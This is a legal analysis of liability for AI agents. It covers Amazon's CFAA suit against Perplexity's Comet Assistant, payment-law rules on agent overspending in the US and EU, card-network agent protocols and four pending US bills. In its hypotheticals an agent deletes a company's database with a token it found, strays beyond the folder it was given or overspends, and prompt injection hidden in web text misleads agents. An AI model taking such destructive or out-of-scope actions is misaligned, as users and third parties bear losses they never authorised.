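Perplexity's web browser, Comet, runs on the user's computer and has an optional agent called the Assistant. Suppose Nadia is logged in to Amazon and tells the Assistant to buy a pack of printer paper. As Rijo explains in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (2026), the Assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site. Nadia's browser follows these instructions and receives the next page from Amazon. Perplexity is the agent developer, Nadia is the deployer and Amazon is the tool operator.

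The Assistant works inside Nadia's logged-in session, without a separate access token that has its own scope, so Amazon's servers will generally let it do whatever she could do herself.

Amazon had told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products were not welcome in the store. According to SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026), the dispute centered on the *user-agent string*, a line of text that identifies a browser to a website. Amazon wanted a string that revealed the Assistant so that it could block the Assistant, but Perplexity chose not to use one. Amazon tried technical blocks, which worked at first, and sent a cease-and-desist letter. In November 2025 it sued under the CFAA and section 502 of California's Penal Code, the same state law that LASST invokes against OpenAI.

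### The injunction of March 2026

On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney in San Francisco granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. The order barred Perplexity from using AI agents in the protected parts of Amazon's systems and required it to destroy data it had obtained there, as eWeek reported in *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*.

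Chesney relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). Power ran a rival social network whose users gave it access to their Facebook accounts, and it kept using that access after Facebook told it to stop. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that Power needed permission from both the users and Facebook. It compared Facebook to a bank that ejects a visitor who has borrowed a friend's safe-deposit key but arrives carrying a shotgun. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) notes that no court had previously applied this reasoning to AI agents. On Chesney's reading, Nadia's permission was not enough once Amazon had withdrawn its own.

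The order never took effect, although Rijo writes that it had kept Comet out of Amazon accounts. Chesney delayed it for a week, and on 17 March the Ninth Circuit suspended it pending Perplexity's appeal, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

### Why the appeals court decided that the user enters

At the June hearing, Judge Eric Tung suggested that the user might be giving Perplexity a key that Perplexity then used to enter Amazon's computers. He added that much of the case depended on finding the proper analogy, according to a Stockopedia news report. On 4 August the three judges vacated the injunction in an opinion by Judge Milan Smith that rejected the key analogy.

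Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) sets out the judges' reasoning. They first found that Perplexity's own computers do not communicate with Amazon's, since only the user's browser does. They then considered whether Perplexity enters Amazon's computers by using the Assistant as its tool. The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer, which means a person or a company. The Assistant is neither, so it cannot be the one accessing a computer. The Supreme Court had defined access in *Van Buren* (2021) as entering a computer system or part of one, and receiving screenshots and sending back instructions did not, by themselves, amount to entry. On this reasoning, the user, Nadia, is the one who enters Amazon's computers, with the Assistant's help.

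The judges also applied the *rule of lenity*, under which courts read an ambiguous criminal statute in the defendant's favour. If Perplexity's access were unlawful, its users might be guilty of helping it, and the judges doubted that Congress had meant to criminalise shopping with an agent.

*Power Ventures* remains good law. *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization* (Wu, 2026) explains that the judges confined the case to the question of permission, because the earlier court had assumed that Power was accessing Facebook. The claim under California's section 502 failed for the same reason as the federal one. Section 502 defines access more broadly, but the judges held that it still depends on which person accesses the computer or causes the access.

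This part of the ruling bears on LASST's case, which relies on the words "causes to be accessed". OpenAI could cite it to argue that supplying an agent's instructions is not enough to meet that wording. The comparison is poor, because the Hugging Face intrusion had no outside user in Nadia's position. A federal court's reading of a California statute also does not bind the state judge in San Francisco.

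### What the court left open

The judges decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win on "access", using the evidence available at an early stage. They left several other questions for later:

- **Permission.** They did not decide whether Amazon could withdraw authorisation from an agent that a customer had invited.
- **Loss.** Chesney had accepted that Amazon met the CFAA's $5,000 threshold, and ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) points out that the appeals court did not review the point.
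- **Other claims.** The opinion expressly leaves open whether Perplexity can avoid liability in tort for what the Assistant does. A footnote adds that Amazon may still regulate access through its terms of service.
- **Control.** The judges did not decide whether a developer with more control over its agent would itself be entering the website.

The last question matters most for newer products. Wu gives the example of OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, which works on its own virtual computer. If the developer's machine contacts the shop directly, the developer can't rely on the main fact in Perplexity's favour. The table applies the court's reasoning to the other cases.

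| Case | Computer that contacts the service | Who "accesses" the service |
|---|---|---|
| Comet on Amazon | The user's | The user, on the present evidence |
| Power Ventures on Facebook | Power's | Power, as the court assumed |
| Maria's agent, if it runs on its developer's servers | The developer's | Undecided |
| Cursor on Railway | Probably PocketOS's | Probably PocketOS |
| OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face | Computers that OpenAI's agents were using | Presumably OpenAI, though a claimant must still prove intent |

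A website that loses under the CFAA can still win a claim for breach of its user agreement. hiQ, a company that collected data from LinkedIn profiles, won an important CFAA ruling in the Ninth Circuit. A lower court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and hiQ accepted a judgment for $500,000, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026).

Amazon asked the Ninth Circuit on 18 August to rehear the case with a larger panel. The Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group, supported the request, complaining that the ruling created "profound uncertainty" about when an agent's operator is answerable for the agent (MLex, *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI*, 2026). The court refused on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

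The latest reported step is an amended complaint of 21 September. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with the activity of Perplexity's own servers, and that Amazon now relies on contract law. If Amazon proves that Perplexity's servers do contact Amazon's, the trial court could reach a different conclusion on access without disagreeing with the Ninth Circuit.

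### Who pays for a wrong order

Nadia may not have to pay for the Assistant's mistakes, even if she is the one who accesses Amazon. For example, the Assistant might order 40 packs of paper instead of one. Returning the other 39 would cost her $5 a pack in postage, or $195 in total.

The finding on access identifies who entered Amazon's computers, but it does not determine who bears the $195. A claim for the postage depends on what Perplexity promised and whether it took reasonable care. Nadia might still lose because of two obstacles that existed before the ruling. Her contract with Perplexity may limit the company's liability, and California's economic loss rule would obstruct a negligence claim because she has lost only money.

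The difference is clearer when someone is injured. Suppose Nadia asks for biscuits without peanuts, the Assistant orders some that contain them, and an allergic guest needs $6,000 of hospital treatment. The guest could sue Perplexity for designing the Assistant carelessly and Nadia for serving the biscuits without reading the packet. Under section 1714.46, neither could use the defense that the Assistant caused the harm autonomously, because Perplexity developed it and Nadia used it. If a jury found them equally at fault, the guest could still collect all $6,000 from Perplexity, since California makes negligent defendants jointly liable for medical bills. Perplexity could not defeat the claim by arguing that Nadia, not Perplexity, accessed Amazon.

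Agent developers will nevertheless find the opinion useful, because it describes the agent as the user's tool. Cursor could quote it to argue that PocketOS used a tool to delete its own database. That would fairly describe who sent the command, but a toolmaker can be liable for a badly designed tool.

Where the software runs is an even worse guide to who should pay. Wilson Sonsini advises developers to avoid direct connections between their servers and the websites their agents visit. That may protect developers from hacking claims, but it doesn't make the agents any safer. Tomas would lose the same scans whether Maria's agent sent the command from her laptop or from its developer's data centre.

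Nadia does risk Amazon enforcing its terms against her. In comments published with McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), the law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could bring claims against users after the ruling. Amazon's terms allow it to close the accounts of people who direct agents in breach of its rules, but Wu found nothing in the court record to suggest that it had done so to any Comet user. Suing Nadia over unwanted clicks would earn Amazon little money and attract a lot of bad publicity.

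### The security argument and the right to delegate

Amazon complained in its petition for a rehearing that the ruling weakened websites' power to set terms for "potentially destructive AI agents" entering secure systems, according to MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*. In the example of the armed visitor to the bank, the friend who lends the key can't judge the danger to other customers, and the bank has to protect all of them. An agent that leaks passwords or follows instructions hidden in a product review could also cause trouble for sellers and Amazon.

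Amazon began blocking another shopping agent, Meta's Muse, on 20 September after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the product. Constantin reports Amazon's complaints that Muse does not identify itself and appears to capture and store customers' login details. Meta had already said that Muse cannot see users' passwords. Amazon had less support for its case against Perplexity, and the appeals court found its evidence of cybersecurity risk limited.

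The counterargument is that an account holder may choose who acts for her. Wu cites the legal scholar Orin Kerr's view that opening an account gives the holder rights and gives her agents narrower ones. On this view, Amazon's block targeted Nadia's choice of software, even though her password was still valid. The Knight First Amendment Institute argued in a brief to the court that journalists and researchers also rely on tools that work through users' accounts, and that hacking law should not prevent them from doing so.

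Wu would therefore presume that an agent carrying out its user's task inherits her authorisation, wherever the software runs. The presumption would end if the developer used the session for its own purposes, such as collecting data for another project. This test is better than one based on the server's location, but it is awkward to apply to mistakes. When Maria's agent left Drafts, it exceeded what she had delegated but served no purpose of the developer's. Wu's exception would not apply, so the developer would probably escape a hacking claim. That seems right for a criminal statute, provided courts don't treat the inherited authorisation as a defence to Tomas's claim for the scans.

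Amazon has a stronger case for requiring agents to identify themselves than for blocking them. A shop that knows it is dealing with an agent could ask for confirmation of a large order, which it cannot do if the request is disguised. But Perplexity has a reason to hide the Assistant, because Amazon wanted it identified so that Amazon could block it. Amazon also has its own shopping agent, Buy for Me, which buys from other retailers' sites. Congress is considering a statutory right to delegate to agents, which could remove Perplexity's reason to hide the Assistant if it came with a duty to identify the agent.

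### Why a right to exclude does not create a duty

Amazon claims a *right to exclude*: it may turn an agent away and ask a court to help. A *duty to exclude* would make Amazon liable to somebody else for letting in an agent it should have kept out. In the bank example, the bank may eject the armed visitor whatever his friend says. If it lets him stay and he shoots another customer, its liability depends on what it knew and what care it owed that customer. *Power Ventures* concerned only the right to exclude, as does Amazon's lawsuit, so even a complete victory for Amazon would not require it to compensate a customer whose agent ordered 40 packs of paper.

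After the ruling, Amazon can still refuse agents by blocking them technically and enforcing its terms. But it can't use hacking law against a developer whose product works the way the judges understood Comet to work.

When assessing whether Amazon's reputation was in danger, the judges thought that shoppers who chose the Assistant would hold it, not Amazon, responsible for a worse shopping experience. This prediction about customers' opinions does not settle questions of duty or compensation.

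Being able to recognise agents could still count against a service. Wu quotes a declaration that Amazon's engineers analysed network traffic to create a "digital fingerprint" that identifies Comet. A company with such a tool can hardly claim that it cannot tell agents from other visitors. Suppose Amazon readmitted Muse with no change to how it handles login details, and thieves then used stolen details to empty a customer's $500 gift-card balance. The customer could cite Amazon's own complaint about Muse as evidence that Amazon had foreseen the danger.

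The argument is much weaker when the agent makes an ordinary mistake. Amazon can identify the software by its fingerprint but, like Maria's storage company, never receives the user's instruction. Blocking one agent also doesn't prove that a service has checked the others for safety, since it may have blocked a competitor for commercial reasons. If courts treated every block as a promise that the remaining agents were safe, services would have a reason to stop looking for agents at all.

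Unlike Amazon, Railway was promoting its service to users of AI agents. That makes agents' mistakes easier for Railway to foresee, and the company would struggle to argue that PocketOS's agent was unwelcome.

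## Payment law, where the service must check authority

A bank is also a tool operator: it receives an order with valid credentials and moves money, usually without knowing what the customer told the agent. Unlike a cloud host, a bank must pay for some of the orders it wrongly carries out, often regardless of its contract terms. Its liability depends on the country and on whether the customer is a business or a consumer.

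### The American rule for business transfers

Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that the states have enacted, governs electronic transfers from business accounts. It does not cover card payments. The loss starts with the bank, which must refund an unauthorised payment with interest under section 4A-204. Section 4A-202 gives the bank two ways to shift the loss to the customer:

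- It can show that the customer authorised the order or is bound by it under the law of agency.
- It can show that it checked the order using a security procedure that the customer had agreed to. The procedure must be commercially reasonable, and the bank must have followed it in good faith, together with any written instruction from the customer restricting which orders to accept. The customer then bears the loss even if nobody authorised the payment.

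A judge decides whether the procedure was reasonable for this customer and this bank, considering the customer's wishes, the usual size and frequency of the customer's payments, the alternatives offered and what similar banks use. It doesn't have to be the best procedure available. Under the newer wording in the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *336.4A-202 Authorized and Verified Payment Orders*, the bank has to prove only that it met its own obligations under the procedure.

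Under Section 4A-203, the customer can still shift the loss back to the bank by proving that the order came neither from anyone the customer had entrusted with payments nor from anyone who got into its systems or obtained the credentials from a source it controlled. A company that gave its agent the bank password could hardly prove this.

### How a court judged Ocean Bank's procedure

The First Circuit's *Patco Constr. Co., Inc. v. People's United Bank* (2012) shows how demanding the test can be. In May 2009, thieves took $588,851.26 from Patco, a small property developer in Maine, in six transfers. They used an employee's ID, her password and the answers to her security questions. Ocean Bank, a division of People's United, blocked or recovered $243,406.83, leaving Patco with a loss of $345,444.43.

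The bank's software had flagged the payments, but nobody at the bank was reading its risk scores. Patco used online banking mainly to pay wages on Fridays from its own office, and its largest such payment had been $36,634.74. The thieves used an unfamiliar device and sent much larger sums to people Patco had never paid. Patco's payments normally scored between 10 and 214 on a scale from 0 to 1,000, but the first theft scored 790. Patco learned of the thefts six days later, when a notice about some failed transfers arrived by post.

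A high score triggered the security questions, but since June 2008 the bank had asked them for every payment above $1, so a suspicious payment got no extra check. Asking so often also gave *keyloggers*, programs that secretly record typing, more chances to capture the answers.

The trial judge ruled for the bank, but the appeals court reversed. It found the procedure commercially unreasonable because the bank had raised the risk of fraud, ignored Patco's habits, and neither reviewed the warnings nor passed them on. The judges stressed that the combination of these failures made the procedure unreasonable. They also noted that other banks with the same software reviewed suspicious payments by hand or took another precaution, and that Ocean Bank began doing so after the theft.

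Patco's contract made the bank liable only for gross negligence and capped that liability at six months' fees, much like the cap in Cursor's terms. Parties generally cannot contract out of Article 4A's rules on unauthorised orders, so such a cap protects a bank far less than it protects a software company. The judges dismissed Patco's negligence claim because Article 4A already sets the standard of care. They did not decide what Patco itself should have done, and the parties settled later that year.

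An overspending agent would be harder to detect than Patco's thieves. It would probably use the company's normal credentials and perhaps pay a familiar supplier, so the amount might be the only warning. If the company often pays $5,000 invoices, a payment of that size would look normal too.

### Consumer accounts and the exception for shared access

Regulation E covers debit cards and other electronic transfers from American consumers' accounts. If a thief uses Maria's lost card to take $5,000 and she tells the bank within two business days of discovering the loss, she bears at most $50. If she waits longer, she can bear up to $500. If a theft appears on her statement and she doesn't report it within 60 days, she can bear the full amount of later thefts. Her carelessness does not raise these limits, even if she wrote the PIN on the card. A bank that never gave her the required information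 about her liability cannot hold her liable for any of the loss, according to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act*.

These limits apply only to "unauthorized" transfers. Under the definition reproduced in BankersOnline's *Part 1005*, a transfer is unauthorized only if someone other than the consumer started it without actual authority and the consumer got no benefit from it. The definition excludes transfers by a person to whom the consumer "furnished" the card, code or other means of access, unless she has told the bank that this person may no longer use it. Under the official commentary, a consumer who lends her card to a relative is fully liable if the relative exceeds the permission she gave.

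Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) applies the same rule to AI agents and considers liability between customer and bank largely settled. The Consumer Bankers Association (CBA) also warns that consumers may have to pay for their agents' mistakes. CBA members benefit from that reading, but the rule's wording supports it.

Arguing that an agent is software, not a "person", would probably not help Maria. If the agent is only her tool, she started the transfer herself, so it is not unauthorised. If the law attributes the agent's actions to its developer, the exception applies because she furnished the developer with access. She therefore loses more when an agent she trusted overspends than when a stranger steals her card.

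She has better arguments on other facts:

- **A fake agent.** The CFPB's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs*, from the federal consumer finance regulator, confirm that someone tricked into sharing her login has not furnished it. A fraudulent app that poses as a shopping agent should fall under this answer.
- **Found credentials.** If the agent discovers her card number in a file, as PocketOS's agent found its token, she can argue that she never furnished it.
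- **Prompt injection.** Maria gave a genuine agent access willingly, and a stranger's hidden text deceived the agent later. She would argue that the stranger started the transfer, while the bank would point to the access she had granted. The CFPB's answer about tricked consumers does not settle this.

Regulation E also requires banks to correct errors, including an "incorrect" transfer. Dickinson Bradshaw's *New Reg E Liability* (2026) raises the possibility that banks will bear the losses from agents' mistakes. But a bank that received an order for $5,000 and sent $5,000 has made no mistake of its own, so the error rule seems a weak basis for a refund. Maria's remaining claim would be against the agent developer, where Goodwin sees the real legal risk.

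Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025) explains that credit cards have separate rules, which limit a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use to $50. The limit applies only if the person using the card had no actual, implied or apparent authority. In *Martin v. American Express* (1978), an Alabama cardholder had lent his card to a business associate, with permission to charge up to $500. The associate ran up about $5,300. The cardholder had to pay, although he had asked American Express in writing not to let the charges exceed $1,000.

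### Consent and refunds in the European Union

Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2), a payment is authorised only if the payer has consented to it, as Ashurst explains in its discussion of AI agents. The bank must refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. A payer whose card or login was lost, stolen or misused bears at most €50 of the loss, unless she acted fraudulently or with gross negligence.

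PSD2 also requires *strong customer authentication* for most online payments. The payer must supply two of three kinds of proof: something she knows, such as a PIN; something she has, such as her phone; and something she is, such as a fingerprint. For a remote payment, the resulting code must be tied to a specific amount and payee. If Maria's phone displays "€5,000" and she approves it, she has consented to €5,000, whatever she told the agent earlier.

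When an agent makes a payment without anyone supervising it, Osborne Clarke expects disputes over whether the user authorised the payee, the amount and the timing, and whether anyone can prove it. If Maria gave the agent both her PIN and control of the approval app, the bank would argue that she had consented in the agreed form, or at least that she had been grossly negligent.

Maria's position is better if the agent's developer is licensed as a *payment initiation service*, a company that sends payment orders from customers' accounts at other banks. She can then claim her refund from her own bank, which can recover the money from the service if the service caused the unauthorised payment. Ashurst asks whether companies that run agents that make payments will need this licence.

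A new Payment Services Regulation is meant to replace most of these rules. The text that the Council of the European Union published in April 2026 forbids banks from verifying the consent that a customer gave to a payment initiation service, and treats requiring such a check as a prohibited obstacle to the service's access. The service must have the customer's consent and may not change the amount or payee.

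The bank must enforce limits it knows about. Under Article 51, it must let customers set a maximum for each payment or period, and it may not execute an order above it. When a customer raises the limit remotely, the increase takes effect after four hours by default. This delay could stop an agent from raising its own limit and spending the money immediately, unless the customer has switched the delay off.

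Article 49 would also make a payment unauthorised if a third party started or changed it without the user's consent. This would help Maria if a stranger's hidden text changed the payee. According to the recitals, a bank could not rely solely on its record of strong authentication to prove that she had authorised a payment.

The regulation is not yet law. The Council adopted its position on 29 October 2026 by 27 votes to none, and Parliament's second reading was still to come in early November (Berryman, 2026, *Two EU sites, two clocks*). According to Radiocor's *Ue*, the rules will apply in stages 18 to 21 months after publication. If the regulation is published in early 2027, they would start to apply in the second half of 2028.

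British lawyers are debating the same problem. Pinsent Masons gives the example of a user who lets an agent spend £100 a month without approving each payment. It suggests that regulators might split authorisation into stages, starting with what the user allowed the agent to do. Freshfields (2026) looks to the existing approach to *authorised push payment fraud*, where a criminal tricks someone into sending money. Under the British reimbursement rules, the sending and receiving firms normally split the refund equally. That approach would fit prompt injection better than an agent's own miscalculation, because it applies only to fraud.

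### An agent told to spend 500 sends 5,000

Suppose a customer tells an agent to spend at most 500 on office chairs. The agent misreads the price list and transfers 5,000 to a dealer. A solvent dealer would normally have to return the overpayment, but this one goes bankrupt before delivering anything. Who bears the loss depends heavily on whether the customer had also set the limit at the bank or had only told the agent about it.

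| Customer | Limit only in the conversation | Limit also set at the bank |
|---|---|---|
| American business | Customer bears $5,000, if the bank followed a reasonable procedure | Bank probably refunds $5,000 with interest |
| American consumer | Customer bears $5,000 | Unclear; *Martin* favours the bank |
| EU consumer, agent run by a licensed payment initiation service | Bank refunds €5,000 and can claim it from the service | Same result, with stronger evidence |
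| EU consumer, agent uses her own login | Customer probably bears €5,000 | Customer has a good claim, especially under the new regulation |

The American business has to give its limit to the bank in writing, and early enough for the bank to act on it. If the bank then ignores the limit, it can no longer rely on its security procedure and would have to prove that the business authorised the order, which is difficult when the business had told it the opposite. The bank might still argue that the business had authorised the first $500 and owed it that much. A bank can also avoid being bound by such limits through its account agreement, because it need not follow a customer's instruction that violates a written agreement between them.

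The company could also turn to section 4A-205, which covers mistakes in the order itself. If the bank had agreed to query any order above $500 and failed to do so, the company would owe only the $500 it intended to pay, and the bank would bear the other $4,500. Without such an agreement, a customer generally has to pay for its own typing errors, and presumably for its agent's.

In the EU, the consumer with a licensed service still has to deal with the evidence, which might include a log from the service in which she appears to approve €5,000. Article 51 of the new regulation makes her case against the bank simpler, because the amount of the order and the limit are both in the bank's records. But the article does not provide for a refund, so she would have to claim under the rules on unauthorised payments or under her contract.

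### What the card networks' agent rules can prove

A bank could enforce the 500 limit more often if the agent passed it on in a form that software can check. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, released in September 2025, does this with digitally signed *mandates*. A mandate can record the user's approval of a particular basket or set conditions for purchases the agent makes while the user is away. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Trigger New Payments Regulatory Questions* points out that Regulation E and existing fraud controls were not designed for AI agents as payers.

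Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol focuses on identity. According to PYMNTS's *The KYA Moment*, it lets a shop tell the card's issuer that a verified, authorised agent started the purchase. This helps the issuer distinguish the agent from an unknown bot, but a verified agent can still overspend. Mastercard's Agent Pay, announced in April 2025, gives registered agents their own payment tokens. Mastercard's later Verifiable Intent standard adds a signed record of what the user authorised, which is closer to the evidence needed in a dispute over 5,000.

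The record helps only if someone checks it before the payment goes through. 11:FS's *Trust is the new infrastructure in agentic commerce* describes one design that keeps the customer's approval and spending limits in a separate mandate record. Older card systems usually check only the payment message, so an issuer could approve 5,000 without checking a signed limit of 500 stored in another database. Electronic Payments International adds that a valid mandate should not automatically make a payment low-risk, since criminals can exploit a legitimate agent.

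Proving the limit also doesn't determine who pays. Suppose the mandate shows a limit of 500, but the agent submitted an order for 5,000, which the shop accepted and the issuer approved. The user can prove the overspend, but the shop delivered what the agent ordered, and the issuer may never have received the mandate. Worldpay's *Agentic commerce liability is still being written* concludes that how the shop, issuer and agent platform share losses remains largely unresolved once a dispute goes beyond straightforward fraud. Davis Wright Tremaine expects dissatisfied customers to try returns and *chargebacks*, in which the card issuer takes the money back from the shop.

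American Express has gone further by offering cover for agents' purchases. Evotek's *Who Is Liable When AI Goes Shopping?* calls such cover necessary because issuers struggle to tell a legitimate agent from a compromised bot. American Express can offer this more easily than Visa or Mastercard because it issues many of its own cards, while they depend on thousands of separate banks to issue theirs.

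### Why a delete command is different

A payment order includes the amount at stake. The bank can compare a payment of 5,000 with the customer's limit and past payments, and it can undo the customer's loss by crediting 5,000 to the account. By contrast, the delete command that Railway received did not indicate what the volume was worth. If a storage company permanently deletes Tomas's scans, a refund will not restore them.

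Payment firms also operate under licences and supervision. The *Patco* judges could consult guidance that American bank regulators had issued in 2005, and could compare Ocean Bank with other banks that used the same software. A judge assessing a cloud host's API would have fewer such benchmarks. The EU security rules for cloud companies are only a partial equivalent.

A bank that loses €500,000 on €1 billion of payments can recover it by charging five cents per €100. It knows the value of each payment, so it can charge more for larger ones or refuse them. A storage company that charges Maria €3 a month would need 250 years of her fees to cover Tomas's €9,000 restoration bill. It could spread such losses across all its customers, as an insurer would, but it does not know whose files are valuable.

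These differences weaken the case for copying the bank's duty to refund, which bears on whether other tool operators should have to enforce an agent's permission. They matter less for prevention, where storage companies have an advantage over banks. Ocean Bank recovered only about 41% of the stolen money because the rest had already moved to other people's accounts. A storage company can keep a copy of a deleted file for as long as it chooses.

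## Four US bills on who pays for agent damage

Statutes decide who bears the loss when a bank customer's payment goes wrong, but American law has no equivalent for a deleted database or a mistaken online order. Four proposals in Congress would each fill part of that gap. Two are bills in Senate committees, one is a bill its sponsors announced in October 2026, and one is a discussion draft. Neither chamber had passed any of them by early December 2026.

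### The AI LEAD Act

Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act (S. 2937) at the end of September 2025. It went to the Judiciary Committee. The text, published as the U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act*, treats AI systems as products and gives victims four possible claims against a developer:

- The developer designed the system carelessly. The victim normally has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk.
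- The developer carelessly failed to warn of a risk that was not obvious.
- The system did not live up to an express promise.
- The system was defective and unreasonably dangerous. The developer is then liable even if it took all possible care.

"Harm" includes financial injury, so the economic loss rule would not stop PocketOS's rental firms from suing. But section 301 would stop most of them, because it lets only individuals, classes of individuals and attorneys general sue. The bill's headings mention harm to businesses, and its definition of "person" includes companies, but section 301 does not list them. If six of the twenty rental firms belonged to people who trade in their own names, only those six could sue, for $1,500 each and $9,000 in total.

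A developer is anyone who designs, codes, produces, owns or substantially modifies an AI system, which covers both Anthropic and Cursor. The six owners' best claim would be that Cursor could have held destructive commands for approval. I doubt the strict liability claim would work, because courts developed the phrase "unreasonably dangerous" for products that injure people.

PocketOS is a deployer, which the bill treats as a developer only if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it, and leaving a token in a readable file is neither. If PocketOS asked, a court would have to dismiss it from the federal case, provided the developer was a party and could pay. According to the sponsors' summary, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, a deployer may have to stand in for a developer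 that is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, and may then claim the money back from the developer. The owners would keep their ordinary state-law claims against PocketOS, since the bill overrides state law only where the two conflict.

Railway neither developed nor used the agent. But the bill's definition of an AI system includes any software that can facilitate actions towards a set objective and uses "algorithmic or computational methods", even static ones. Read literally, that covers Railway's API and most other software. A court would probably reject this reading, but a claimant's lawyer would have good reason to argue for it.

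#### What would happen to the liability caps

Section 201 could help PocketOS itself. It would bar a developer from using its contract with a deployer to waive rights, rule out a court or procedure, or unreasonably limit liability for harm the AI causes, and would make any such terms unenforceable.

In the invented figures used earlier, Cursor's cap was $1,200, or 3% of the $40,000 loss. PocketOS could not bring a federal claim, but it could sue Cursor for breach of contract under state law and argue that the cap was unreasonable. It would still have to prove that Cursor broke a promise. Anthropic's cap could be challenged on the same ground, because Cursor operates Claude for its own customers, which makes it a deployer. Railway's cap would still apply unless its API counted as an AI system.

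The bill would apply to any lawsuit filed after enactment, even if the harm happened earlier, and would give victims four years to sue after discovering the harm and its cause. The six owners would therefore have until about April 2030.

### The AI Agent Accountability Act

Hawley and the Democratic senator Chris Murphy announced this bill on 1 October 2026, according to their release, which Targeted News Service carried. *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) describes it as already introduced. The bill would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, whose intent requirement is the main obstacle to a hacking claim over the Hugging Face incident.

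*美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, by the Taiwanese reporter 葉 (2026), describes a bill from US senators that would set separate liability tests for the operators and developers of AI agents. An operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage or loss through hacking. A developer would be liable if it failed to build in reasonable safeguards against hacking and knew, or should have known, that its agent was capable of hacking. Both could face criminal as well as civil liability, and state attorneys general could bring cases alongside the federal government.

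Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026), reporting on Hawley's plans just before the announcement, described liability for "reckless design". Recklessness means ignoring a known risk, so it would be harder to prove than a "should have known" standard, which can be met by carelessness alone. The lower standard seems reasonable for damages, but it is an unusual basis for a federal crime, and Murphy has said that executives could go to prison.

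The bill might not cover this case, because PocketOS's agent used the company's own token to reach the company's own account, which few people would call hacking. But one existing CFAA offence, knowingly sending a command that intentionally causes damage "without authorization", does not require unauthorised access, and PocketOS never authorised the deletion. If the new developer test applied to that offence, PocketOS could argue that Cursor should have known its agent might send destructive commands with credentials it found.

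Congress would also have to deal with the CFAA's exclusion of civil claims for negligently designed software, because a claim that a developer left out reasonable safeguards looks much like a claim for negligent design.

### The CLAIM Act draft

On 7 October 2026, Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act, according to her release on Targeted News Service. The draft was released for comment before formal introduction, so it has no bill number or committee.

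The draft would hold developers responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). Semafor's Nicholas Wu (2026) writes in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that the draft would make it easier for third parties to sue. PocketOS's rental firms are clearly third parties.

The definition of harm would be the most important part of any final bill for these firms. If it includes lost income, each firm could claim its $1,500 without proving that anyone had been careless. If it covers only injury and damaged property, the firms would again have to argue that bookings are property. PocketOS is Cursor's customer, so it might count as a third party only in a claim against Anthropic.

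### The AI AGENT Act

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, released a draft of the AI AGENT Act on 29 June 2026 and introduced it as S. 5051 on 21 July. PolicySoup's *S. 5051 (119th)* shows the bill in the Senate Commerce Committee and lists no hearings or amendments.

The *AI AGENT Act* is mainly a competition bill. The summary from Sen. Mark Warner's office presents it as a way for start-ups to compete with the biggest technology companies. Goodman (2026), in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray Into Agentic AI Regulation*, sees a chance for independent agents to counterbalance the platforms, for example by finding users the best deals and getting them past manipulative website designs.

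Davis Wright Tremaine's account of S. 5051 describes the same main parts as the June draft: a right to delegate to an agent, open interfaces, agent duties that no contract can waive, and registration with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The thresholds and deadlines below come from the draft, the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), and some may have changed before the bill was introduced.

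#### How an agent would get in

The bill would apply to consumer-facing online services with more than 50 million customers or subscribers in the United States, in fields such as shopping, social media and personal finance. Amazon would surely qualify, but Railway would not, because it serves programmers and has far fewer than 50 million customers.

Suppose Nadia wants an agent to shop for her on Amazon:

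1. The agent's provider registers with the FTC, possibly by vouching for its own compliance. The FTC or a recognised certification body then has 180 days to evaluate the registration.
2. Nadia expressly authorises the agent, within limits and with the option to withdraw.
3. Amazon has to admit the agent through a dedicated interface, on the same terms as Nadia herself. FTC rules would ensure that Amazon could verify that the request really was on her behalf.

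Perplexity's Assistant acts inside the user's own browser. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the bill does not address that design and instead has agents enter through a separate "door". Amazon would then know it was dealing with an agent, but could no longer refuse it access at will.

#### When a platform could refuse

Amazon could block an agent if its provider had not registered, if the agent repeatedly facilitated fraudulent or malicious activity, or if the customer had revoked her consent. It would have to set the privacy and security standards reasonably necessary to address a threat to the platform or users' data, and could refuse agents that did not meet them. It would have to file these standards with the FTC for publication and report suspected violations.

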